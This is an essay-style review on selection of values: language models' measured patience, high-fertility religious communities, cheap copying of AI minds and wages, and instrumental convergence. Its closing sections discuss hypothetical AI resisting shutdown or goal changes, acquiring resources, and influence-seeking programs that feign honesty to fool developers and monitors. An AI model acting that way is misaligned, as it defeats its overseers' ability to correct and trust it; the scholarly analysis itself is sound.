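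Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that language models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people on a standard 27-question test. By the test's usual formula, a dollar due in a year would be worth roughly 39 to 63 cents to the models and 17 cents to the people. The models in *EconEvals* valued it much more highly, at 89 to 96 cents. The two studies tested different models, but a gap this large suggests that the result depends heavily on the test.

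Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account, by offering them a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In some questions the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were right at least 95 per cent of the time. A weaker model that picks the later payment may therefore not have understood the delay.

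Wording can also matter a great deal. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to choose between sums of around 20 cents. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini were much more patient when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented. Some others, including GPT-4o, were less patient. The two that followed the instruction also chose patiently when told to act as an AI, perhaps because they had learned that people expect AIs to think ahead. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not show the pattern expected from ordinary discounting, in which a larger reward makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less so.

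Cook and colleagues inferred models' patience from their choices in a simulated job search. Each day the model received an unemployment benefit and a wage offer, which it could accept permanently or reject in the hope of a better one. A more patient worker would hold out for longer. On average, the models behaved as if a payment due the next day were worth only 20 to 80 per cent as much as one today. Even at 80 per cent, a pound due in ten days would be worth 11p today. But most of the models were small, and a model that underestimated its chances of a better offer would seem less patient than it was. Most models' apparent patience also changed substantially when the same problem was presented as the sale of a financial asset.

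The job search included a stated chance of death each day, which should have made the models settle for lower wages. It had no clear effect on seven of the eight models, and the eighth held out for higher wages. Models like these would probably not become impatient just because they faced replacement.

Attitudes to risk also complicate the measurements. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen altered models' internal activity to make them take more risks, and the models' implied discount rates fell. A model that turns down a delayed payment may therefore be avoiding uncertainty rather than showing impatience.

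Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and other sums after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. At a constant discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a benefit a century away keeps 0.007 per cent of its value, while a hyperbolic curve that starts at about the same rate leaves it 9 per cent. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign that these models give considerable weight to the future. However, they left out models whose choices were inconsistent, and a hyperbolic shape does not show how steeply a model discounts. People also discount hyperbolically, which tends to make them break their plans. Someone may intend to start saving next year but, when the time comes, prefer to wait another year.

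Newer models seem more patient than those of 2023 and 2024, at least in their answers. But none of these experiments gave a model money it could keep and invest, so they provide little evidence about how an AI would manage its own wealth.

### Building impatience in

One proposal is to give AI agents a high discount rate, because very patient agents are hard to steer through market incentives. Pay can influence an AI only while the AI still wants something from people. Suppose an AI has logarithmic utility, earns 5 per cent on its capital and discounts the future at 20 per cent a year. It would spend a fifth of its wealth each year, so its wealth would halve in less than five years and it would soon need to work for people again. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, its wealth would grow by 4 per cent a year until it no longer needed wages.

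Developers may be able to change how patient a model is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion precisely, and similar training might work for patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues made one model much more likely to choose long-term options by altering its internal activity. This method is not reliable for every model, however. Cook and colleagues could shift the apparent patience of Phi 4 over a wide range but could not shift that of Gemma 3 at all. Anyone who can retrain an open model to be impatient can probably also reverse the change.

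Impatience would also do little to restrain an AI powerful enough to take what it wanted, since an impatient AI might take it sooner. Critics of the proposal argue that making AIs want what people want is safer, because their good behaviour would then not depend on payment. They also warn that agents who care little about the future have less reason to keep agreements, because losing a partner's future trust hardly matters to them.

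A further objection is that patient AIs would outcompete impatient ones. If AIs could own property, a few patient ones would be enough. Suppose a patient AI with a discount rate of 1 per cent starts with a millionth of the combined wealth of all the impatient AIs, and everyone earns the same return. If the impatient AIs discount at 20 per cent, the patient one matches their combined wealth in about 73 years. It would have to survive and keep its property that long, and a ban on AI ownership would prevent this form of competition. If developers instead gave the impatient AIs a discount rate of 5 per cent, the patient one would need about 345 years, but the impatient AIs would then hold their wealth steady and have less need to work for people.

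## High-fertility religious communities as a case of selection on values

Selection among savers is slow, and few fortunes last long enough for anyone to observe it. Selection through births is easier to see because a few religious communities have very large families and most of their children stay in the community. The Old Order Amish, who travel by horse and buggy, and the Hutterites, who own property in common, belong to Anabaptism, a Protestant tradition that began in the sixteenth century. Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews in Israel organise their lives around religious study and rabbinic authority.

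The Shakers are the opposite case. This Christian sect, which reached America from England in 1774, required all members to be celibate. It took in orphans and converts and had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century. By the 2020s only two or three were left, in one village in Maine. A celibate community has to replace everyone who dies or leaves with a recruit, and eventually the Shakers could not find enough recruits.

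### Size, births and retention

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults, and very few outsiders join. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years, but growth since 2017 implies about 22 years, and growth in the latest year alone implies 28. One year's estimate is too little to establish a slowdown, but the difference would matter over two centuries. Doubling every 20 years would produce 431 million Amish, while growth at the latest year's rate would produce 58 million.

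Even the current number of Haredim is uncertain. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, use an algorithm to identify them in government records and count 1.31 million, or 12.9 per cent of Israel's population. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, give 1.45 million, or 14.3 per cent. Both reports find that fertility is falling. Cahaner and Malach put it at 7.5 births per woman in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023, while Regev and Miletzky put it at 6.2 now, the lowest in 40 years. Regev and Miletzky also estimate that 13.5 per cent of young Haredim leave the community. Fertility ranges from 5.3 among Sephardic Haredim to 7 among Hasidic ones, so selection may also be changing the mix of groups within Haredi society.

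Forecasts differ widely as a result. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports a projection by the Israel Democracy Institute. Regev and Miletzky expect the Haredi share to reach 23 per cent only in 2065 if fertility stays at 6.2 children per Haredi woman, and 18 per cent if it averages 5. The Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) expects fertility to fall further, to 4.3.

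A fall in Haredi fertility need not weaken selection much if other people's fertility falls too. If Haredi women have 6.2 births each and 13.5 per cent of Haredim leave, each generation is about 2.7 times the size of the last. Non-Haredi Jews, with 2.3 births per woman, multiply by 1.15, so the ratio of Haredim to non-Haredi Jews grows by a factor of about 2.3 per generation. The Taub Center expects secular women's fertility to approach 1.7. With its figures and the same departure rate, the ratio of Haredim to secular Jews would grow by a factor of about 2.2 per generation.

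The Hutterites have changed most. A recent census counted 58,392 Hutterites in 544 North American colonies, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. Until the mid-twentieth century Hutterite women had more than ten births each, and the community still kept 98 per cent of its children into the 1970s. By 1990 births had fallen to 4.8 per woman, partly because people married later, and more members were leaving. The number of colonies grew by only 12.6 per cent between 2009 and 2024, a rate that would double it in almost 90 years. Steven Nolt, who directs the centre that conducted the census, suggests that housing is partly responsible. Colonies build to a fairly standard plan, so a couple cannot add a room for another child as an Amish family can.

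Most Hutterite children stayed in the community even as couples there stopped having about ten children each. High retention therefore doesn't guarantee that children will copy their parents' family size.

### How a small group could become the majority

Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of a population, its women have six children each, and 90 per cent of the children stay. Women in the majority have 1.6 children. If half of all children are girls and everyone survives to have children, the group multiplies by 6 × 0.9 / 2, or 2.7, each generation. The majority multiplies by 0.8 and also gains the people who leave the group, who then have small families like everyone else there. Starting with 100 people:

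| Generation | Group | Majority | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 79.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 7.3 | 64.4 | 10% |
| 3 | 19.7 | 53.7 | 27% |
| 4 | 53.1 | 48.9 | 52% |

The group would overtake the majority in about four generations, or a little over a century. For the first two generations, most people would hardly notice the group, and the total population would shrink by more than a quarter.

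The result depends heavily on both rates staying high:

| Children per woman | Retention | Share after four generations | Generations to reach half | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 52% | 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 70% | 27% | 6 | 59% |
| 6 | 50% | 9% | never | 32% |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | 6 | 83% |
| 3 | 90% | 7% | 10 | 79% |

Low retention slows the group's growth and also limits its final share of the population, because everyone who leaves adds to the majority. With six children per woman, the group never reaches half the population unless it keeps at least 63 per cent of its children. Even at 90 per cent retention, about one person in seven would eventually be outside the group, and most of those people would be leavers or their descendants.

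The projection's least realistic assumption is that rates stay constant. If the group kept 90 per cent of its children but its fertility fell from six to five, then four, then three, it would make up a quarter of the population after four generations instead of half. The Hutterites' fertility fell faster than that.

### Kaufmann's forecast and Rowthorn's gene

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), Kaufmann used differences like these to argue that the developed world will become more religious and conservative in the long run, even without mass conversions, because religious people have more children. According to British Religion in Numbers' review of the book, he expects moderate religion to lose ground to both secularism and fundamentalism, and secularism to lose ground in turn because fundamentalists have higher birth rates.

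Juniewicz (2022), in *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, found that many of the predictions in Kaufmann's book had not come true. Fertility had fallen significantly in most religious groups, including Catholics, Mormons and Muslims, and Old Order Anabaptists were among the few substantial exceptions. This leaves a narrower version of Kaufmann's thesis, in which religious belief alone has not kept families large, but a few religious communities that also live apart still have much larger families than their neighbours.

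Separation may work by limiting what young people can see and copy. If so, it is weakening among the Haredim. Cahaner and Malach report that 69 per cent of them use the internet, up from 28 per cent in 2008. Fertility fell over roughly the same years, though housing costs and women's careers could also explain the decline.

In 2011, the economist Robert Rowthorn modelled how fertility differences between religious and secular people could affect the spread of genes. In the model, culture alone determines how many children people have, but carriers of a certain gene are more likely to become or remain religious. The gene spreads because its carriers are more common in the religious community, where families are larger. Rowthorn calls this "cultural hitch-hiking". The gene spreads more slowly if many people leave the religion, but it still predominates eventually, provided that the fertility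 gap lasts and religious people mostly marry one another. People who leave take the gene with them, so it can become common in the secular population too.

Departures could also make a community better at keeping its children. Suppose half the children have a disposition to stay, and 95 per cent of them stay, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Overall retention is then 85 per cent, and 56 per cent of those who stay have the disposition. If children took after their parents, about three-quarters would have it after five generations, and retention would have risen to 90 per cent. However, Rowthorn's gene is hypothetical, and any such sorting among the Hutterites was too weak to stop retention from falling below its old level of 98 per cent.

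### Whether inherited fertility must raise population again

If people from large families tend to have large families themselves, low birth rates might eventually rise everywhere, even without communities like the Amish. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, found that parents' and children's fertility were positively correlated across 28 developed countries, although the link was no longer growing stronger. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as in the generation of the late 1920s.

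Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, worked out what would follow if the resemblance in family size between parents and children is partly genetic. A woman with six children contributes six people to the next generation and a childless woman none, so children come disproportionately from large families. If women have two children on average, and family sizes vary in the random pattern that Collins and Page assume, the average child grows up in a family with three children. With the heritability of 0.3 that the paper assumes, 30% of this one-child difference carries over, and the next generation averages 2.3 children per woman.

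The same increase recurs every generation and raises European fertility to 2.46 children per woman by the end of the century, compared with 1.83 under the United Nations' projection method. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and is still growing.

The weakness of this forecast is that the same process should already have raised birth rates. In a country that reached low fertility by 1980, it should have added almost half a child per woman by 2025. In most such countries, fertility is lower now than in 1980. Selection may still have been pushing fertility up, but something else has outweighed it.

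In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) model a population in which both parents and other people influence which ways of life children take up. When a way of life with few children first appears, it spreads quickly among those already inclined towards it. People who resist it leave more descendants, and fertility eventually recovers. But the next new way of life may appeal to people who resisted the last one. If new ones keep appearing quickly enough, fertility can stay low. In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran (2016) describes this as lifestyles changing faster than natural selection can respond.

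Other demographers go further and argue that inheritance does not guarantee a recovery even in a stable culture. For a high-fertility group to grow without recruits, its women must average more than two children who stay in it. Suppose they have 2.5 children each and 75 per cent stay, while everyone else has 1.4. Each generation of the group is then about 6 per cent smaller than the last, but its share of the population rises from 1 per cent towards 43 per cent because everyone else declines faster. The population would be dying out even though researchers would find that parents and children had similar family sizes and that the high-fertility group's share was growing.

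These critics also doubt that today's high-fertility groups will keep having large families. Completed family size fell by about a fifth among both religious and non-religious American women between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Religious women still had more children, but both groups could fall below two children per woman even if that gap lasts.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether culture will keep finding new ways to lower fertility. Collins and Page assume that no new ways of life or other shocks will lower fertility, though they concede that such changes are plausible. They suggest, however, that people in rich countries may be running out of large adjustments to make. Contraception is already effective, few children die, and nearly as many women as men have jobs. Any further fall would need a cause that affects people whose families stayed large through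 all those changes. Their critics see no reason why the decline should stop above replacement level.

The Amish and the Haredim are far from shrinking. A group that keeps 85 per cent of its children grows as long as its women have more than about 2.35 children each. If one such group stayed above that level for several centuries, it could reverse a worldwide population decline, however many others fell below it. But the custom of having large families may not last that long. Hutterite births fell by more than half in a few decades.

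### What these communities pass on

The values spreading in these communities favour large families, religious observance and separation from outsiders. They are not clearly the patient, expansionist and resource-hungry values described in the general claim.

The evidence on patience is mixed. Cahaner and Malach report that Haredim save less than other Israeli Jews, and that only 11 per cent hold savings in the capital market, against 28 per cent. But a third of Haredi families are poor, and people with little money may save little even if they hardly discount the future. Haredim also spend much less per head than other Jews. Stefanski and Trew's model treats raising children as a form of saving, so parents of seven would look very patient. Their descendants might still own little, since the inheritance is split among so many children. Whether savers or large families have more influence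 in the long run may depend on how much income still comes from work.

These communities spread into new places. The Amish founded 43 settlements in the year to June 2026. Some founders wanted affordable farmland or rural isolation, and others wanted to get away from a church quarrel. The Amish expand by buying land, and their tradition forbids them to fight for it. When a Hutterite colony nears 150 people, about half of them leave to buy land and build a new colony. The old colony must first save enough to pay for this, even though its members own almost nothing. Selection for large, separate communities can therefore favour accumulating resources, even among people who do not want wealth for its own sake.

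Larger numbers also bring political power. The two main Haredi parties won 8.2 per cent of the Israeli vote in 1992 and 14.1 per cent in 2022. Yet the Haredi way of life relies on other Israelis for money and defence. Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households, and in 2024 only 2,560 Haredi men entered military service. Cahaner and Malach think higher state support probably explains why the number of men in full-time religious study grew by 83 per cent in ten years. According to Tercatin, the Israel Democracy Institute warns that Israel's output could be 10 per cent lower if Haredim do not integrate. If Haredim became a majority, there would be fewer outsiders to pay for their way of life or defend it, and the community might have to change the habits that had made it grow.

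## Cheap copying of minds and the return of subsistence incomes

The Amish and the Haredim get their advantage from large families, but a child takes about twenty years to become a worker. Copying a program that could do a lawyer's job could take only minutes. Several economists think such copying could bring back the poverty Malthus described, at least for people who live on wages.

### The Malthusian trap and the way out

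In a Malthusian economy, population growth pushes incomes down to subsistence because people depend on something they cannot make more of, which for most of history was farmland. In a standard formula where a third of the harvest goes to landowners, doubling the number of farmers raises the harvest by only 59 per cent, so each farmer produces about a fifth less. Better ploughs raise incomes for a while, but more children then survive, and the number of farmers eventually grows until each is as poor as before.

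Industrial countries escaped subsistence incomes because their output grew faster than their populations. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, income per head doubles in about 35 years. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek attributes the roughly twentyfold rise in living standards in advanced countries to the scarcity of human labour. Factories could make more machines but not more workers, so employers had to pay workers more.

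### A $50 wage and a $1 running cost

Copying would end that scarcity. Suppose human contract lawyers earn $50 an hour, and a program can do the same work for $1 an hour in electricity and hardware rental. Anyone who runs another copy at the going wage makes a profit of $49 an hour, so people keep adding copies, and the extra supply pushes the wage down until it reaches $1 and copying is no longer profitable. If employers want four times as many hours each time the wage halves, they will by then be buying 2,500 times as much legal work as before, and human lawyers will still be able to find jobs, but only at $1 an hour.

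Who receives the other $49 depends on what remains scarce. If anyone can make copies and hardware is plentiful, the buyers of legal work receive it, because they now pay $1 for what used to cost $50. If chips are scarce, firms bid up the rent on them until the running cost is close to the wage, and the chips' owners collect most of the difference. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) adds that even if the stock of computing power is fixed, its owners keep collecting this rent only while demand is high enough to use all of its capacity. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its research reports.

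A company that owned the only such program could keep wages up by making few copies, but in this example its profit would be highest at a wage of $2. It would then sell 625 times as many hours as the lawyers used to and earn about 13 times as much as it would by replacing them at $50. If halving the wage only doubled the hours that employers wanted, the company would do best to charge just under $50, though a competitor with a similar program could still undercut it.

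Current AI systems earn no income of their own. The proceeds from their work go to human-owned AI companies, as Growiec and colleagues note. A copy gets its hardware and electricity whether the customer pays $50 or $1, so in that sense it is already at subsistence.

### Hanson's economy of copied people

The argument predates language models. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that researchers would learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer before they could write equally intelligent software. These "uploads" would have ordinary human motives and could decide for themselves whether to be copied.

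Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to find its own job. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its own computer. If a few lawyers reason this way and nobody stops them, the wage falls close to the lowest any of them will accept. Copies of the lawyer who accepts the least might then make up much of the profession. Lawyers who refused to be copied would still see their wages fall.

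Hanson expected total wealth to rise and thought that people who never uploaded could share in it. Someone who owned shares in firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still grow richer. But many people own no such assets. *Superintelligence 18* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that most people might become "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". Both could be right if Hanson's prediction applies to people who start with more capital and Bostrom's to people who start with less.

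Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) develops this scenario and calls the uploads "ems". In the scenario, many ems exist for only a few hours, to do one task. In *Ems Like Alters?*, Hanson argues that groups of copies will come to hold whatever attitudes make them most productive as a group, even if that means casually ending copies when convenient.

Hanson imagined that human brains would be uploaded before capable AI arrived, but capable AI came first. The argument about wages requires only a capable worker that is cheap to copy, whether or not it is an uploaded brain. A company can copy a language model without needing the model to agree that the copy's life would be worth living.

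### Land, energy and who owns them

Even if wages collapse, people can live well if they own whatever remains scarce. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, described humans and AI agents in the same terms. Both use resources, supply labour, and multiply when they receive more than they need to maintain themselves. In a simple version of the model, output is

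*Y* = *T*^*α* (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1−*α*)

Here *T* is the fixed supply of a resource such as land or energy, and *α* is the share of output that goes to its owners. *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities.

Suppose humans and machines are equally productive, a human needs 50 times as many resources as a machine, and landowners receive a third of output. If humans own all the land, machines multiply until the wage is 2 per cent of what a human needs to live. But output is about 1,100 times what it would be without machines, and land rent can support about 380 times as many people. If machines own all the land, humans have only their wages and die out.

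In Korinek's analysis, if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless humans keep all the income beyond the machines' subsistence, machines have no use for the resources that go into human goods, or machines need something that only human labour can provide. The second exception looks unlikely to help, because machines already use land and a great deal of electricity.

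Machines could acquire the land without seizing it. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, also from 2018, Korinek notes that they could accumulate resources within the market by being more productive or more patient than humans. One policy he lists is a "human reservation", which would give people restricted property rights. Without restrictions on sale, impatient people could sell their land to patient machines, just as they might sell an equal stake in the capital stock.

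### Whether demand could keep pace

Wages need not fall if the demand for work grows as fast as the number of copies. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce inputs. Any group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy, they would therefore not accept lower total pay elsewhere.

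Some workers could still lose badly, because a group's wages would drop at once if software suddenly became able to do the last task in which the group had specialised. Restrepo also concedes that the argument fails if workers in the zone must compete with the AI economy for land or energy, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. He and Korinek therefore disagree largely about whether the supply of some essential resource stays fixed.

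Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks faster innovation could keep wages rising for many years after machines can do all human work. It could not do so forever, because productivity growth of only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the supply of land and energy again limits output, and adding more copies lowers wages. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years and two in three within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

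Past automation gives some support for short-run optimism. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also find that labour's share is still above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. But that level depends on the ratio of capital to labour, and nobody could add workers by copying them during those decades, so the past is a poor guide if copies count as additional labour.

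The effects would probably reach some workers long before others. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a transition in which workers whom AI can replace earn exactly what the AI costs, while workers whose labour complements AI earn a separate wage. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that people could keep some essential physical jobs for a long time, because moving around and handling objects can take far more computing than logic. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower in 2030 than they would have been without AI, and other wages grow faster than they otherwise would. Office workers would suffer a serious loss, but their wages would stay far above subsistence.

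Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, computing work that costs $50 today would cost $1 in about eighteen months. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of frontier models at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. However, when Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee.

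### Limits on copying

Governments might restrict copying before wages fell that far. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) explains why generous welfare payments would make restrictions urgent. Suppose a country of 100 million people pays each of them $20,000 a year from a fixed annual budget of $2 trillion. If 100,000 digital minds qualify for equal payments and their number doubles every month, the annual payment falls by half within ten months and to about $19 after twenty. Humans could not live on that, although some digital minds might.

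Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who creates a digital mind might have to post a bond large enough to support it, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. Copies might also have to share a single vote with their creator. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people would accept similar rules for themselves if a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Without such rules, an owner also has reason to delete a running mind as soon as a newer one can earn more on the same hardware.

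A limit on copying minds that covered only some countries would do little to protect wages, because work such as a lawyer's can be done from abroad. Hanson expected uploads to appear somewhere unless there was a world government or strong international agreement, and thought people might make copies secretly even then. Billions of copies would need data centres and power stations, though, which are much harder to hide than a file. Hanson also warned that delay could make the eventual change more sudden, since computers would be cheaper by then.

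### Which minds get copied

If copying a person requires their consent, low wages favour people who are capable, accept hardship, and do not mind their copies living in poverty. Hanson thinks investors would speed up this selection by looking for such people, since they would be the most likely to repay their loans. But the selection might not change other values much. A commenter quoted in *Superintelligence 18* points out that willing people may be easy to find, including egoists who do not care what happens to their copies. If a tenth of good lawyers were willing, employers could still choose among them for skill, and those chosen might have ordinary views about everything else.

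Owners who decide which AIs are copied can select for the traits they want. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people with foresight may breed AIs to be docile and obedient, much as farmers bred domestic animals, and that the serious danger would come from AIs that reproduced without supervision.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) reaches a much darker conclusion. Firms in its model choose which machines to use, yet the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make nothing but machines. Each machine divides its output between goods for people and new machines that run the same software. In an efficient economy, every machine makes one replacement. Suppose a small software error leads a machine to make 1.01 replacements. If nothing stops this, it will have about 145 descendants after 500 rounds. If buyers could read the software, they would pay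 less for such machines, and the error would die out. But if buyers see only a noisy measure of output, they can hardly tell a slightly faulty machine from a good one. As the error gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the reproductive advantage, so small errors can spread.

That result depends on strong assumptions. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post, suggests that rising production costs could slow the machines' spread, and that people could write better contracts than the model allows. Firms can also check a copied program against the original, character by character. They cannot do this when one AI trains a different one, so the model may fit new generations of AI better than exact copies.

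Willingness to multiply can conflict with saving. Suppose two families of uploads, the Hazels and the Larches, have $1 million each, and a copy costs $1 to run for each hour it works. At a wage of $5 an hour, a copy that works 8,000 hours a year earns a profit of $32,000, so both families gain by making copies. Later the wage falls to 90 cents. The Hazels enjoy company and keep 125 copies running at a total loss of $100,000 a year, so their money runs out in ten years. The Larches stop copying when the wage reaches $1, invest at 3 per cent, and have $1.34 million by then. Hanson expects that in the long run families too reluctant to copy will fall behind, as will those that copy for its own sake, although the latter will be more numerous for a while.

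Selection could also favour uploads that are less troubled by the death of a copy. An upload might send ten copies to start risky businesses, knowing that nine will probably go broke and lose the computers they run on. An upload that regards this as little worse than forgetting an evening will take opportunities that others refuse. Hanson expects selection to favour roughly logarithmic attitudes to short-term gambles, as the Kelly rule prescribes.

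It is less clear that uploads would be patient, because they could think much faster than people. Hanson describes one that runs 260 times as fast as a human brain. If it discounts the future by 1 per cent for each year it experiences, it would value a benefit one calendar year away at only about 7.5 per cent of the same benefit now. Fast uploads might therefore save very little unless they could also make wealth grow much faster. If they could, interest rates would rise, and slower minds, including ordinary humans, would have more reason to save.

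A copied mind that earns $1 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run has nothing to save, however patient it is. Low wages may therefore select for cheap, willing workers, while returns on capital select for patient owners. Most minds could then be poor, while a few owners who rarely copied themselves held most of the land and hardware.

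## Selection for power-seeking, and whether other values can copy it

An owner who keeps buying land and hardware may simply like owning things, or may want them for another purpose, such as building hospitals. There are two arguments for expecting agents to gather resources whatever they ultimately want, one about how a clever agent would reason and the other about which agents become common.

### Why a clever agent would want resources

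Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Omohundro's talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would stop people from turning it off, because a robot that is off plays no games. It would try to get more computers, because more computing power would improve its chess. It would also resist any change to its goal, because a robot that came to prefer draughts would play less chess.

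Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and stated it more carefully. Some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even a small goal might not limit how much an agent acquires. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring equipment to check that it really had 32, if it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. Impatience might not limit acquisition either. An agent that discounts the future steeply cares little about resources it could gain in a thousand years, but it cares equally little about what it would have to give up then to get them.

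Bostrom's thesis has limits. Agents that can't easily gather or use resources may find doing so not worth the effort, and Bostrom concedes that rivals of similar power complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself, and that one agent's power need not leave another worse off. It treats a built-in dislike of seeking power as no less likely than a built-in liking for it. But even if the two were equally common at first, selection could make one much more common than the other.

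### Rules that plan nothing

Suppose a large new city has 100 vending machines, and each earns a yearly profit of 10 per cent of its price. Each machine has a fixed rule for how its profit is used. For ten machines, all of the profit is spent on more machines with the same rule. For another thirty, half is spent this way, and for the remaining sixty, all of it goes to the owners.

| Years | Reinvest all | Reinvest half | Reinvest nothing | Share that reinvest all |
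|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 10% |
| 50 | 1,174 | 344 | 60 | 74% |
| 100 | 137,806 | 3,945 | 60 | 97% |

After a century, nearly every machine in the city is dedicated to gathering resources, although no machine wants anything or can foresee the next day. This population-level instrumental convergence requires variation and persistence, but not intelligence or explicit goals. If all the machines had started with the same rule, there would have been nothing to select. If a technician had randomly reassigned the rules every New Year, in the original proportions, the full reinvestors would never have made up more than 11 per cent.

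Machines that reinvest nothing do worse when there is competition for something limited. In the table, all sixty of them remain, and only their share of the total falls. If the city had room for just 100 machines, and machines of every kind were equally likely to be replaced by new ones, only about four of the sixty would be left after fifty years.

The two kinds of convergence can also lead to different behaviour. The chess robot would stop collecting computers if another one no longer improved its play. The vending machines would keep buying machines even after the city had enough to meet demand, until their losses stopped them.

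Selection can produce what looks like good judgement. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of AI agents, such as the deployed copies of one model. All the copies follow the same policy and face the same situation in each generation, and selection favours the policy that makes the lineage grow fastest in the long run. Suppose that in 60 per cent of years bold copies double and cautious copies vanish, and that in the other years the reverse happens. A lineage that is always bold dies out in its first bad year. A lineage whose copies each act boldly with a probability of 60 per cent grows by a fifth in good years and shrinks by a fifth in bad ones. Its long-run growth is about 2 per cent a year, the same as the Kelly bettor's on the 60 per cent coin. Yet each copy's survival depends on a single guess, and no copy needs to know the odds.

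### Influence-seeking in trained systems

When developers train an AI, they in effect search through a huge number of possible programs and keep those that score well. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this search may find programs that seek influence. If such a program understood its situation, it would score well in order to get more influence from developers. Christiano compares these programs to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. All of these tend to expand once they appear in a large system, and they can come to dominate it unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back.

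This account combines the two kinds of convergence. The program reasons its way to good behaviour during training, and selection then makes programs like it common. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such programs. Many goals could lead a program to seek influence, and far fewer would match what its developers intended. But training changes programs gradually, so a program might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from scheming. Christiano still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

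Power-seeking could then be hard to remove. If a company gives more authority to programs that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a program that seeks authority. Any monitor has to understand the situation better than the program it watches, and if the monitors are also AIs, the same pressure applies to them.

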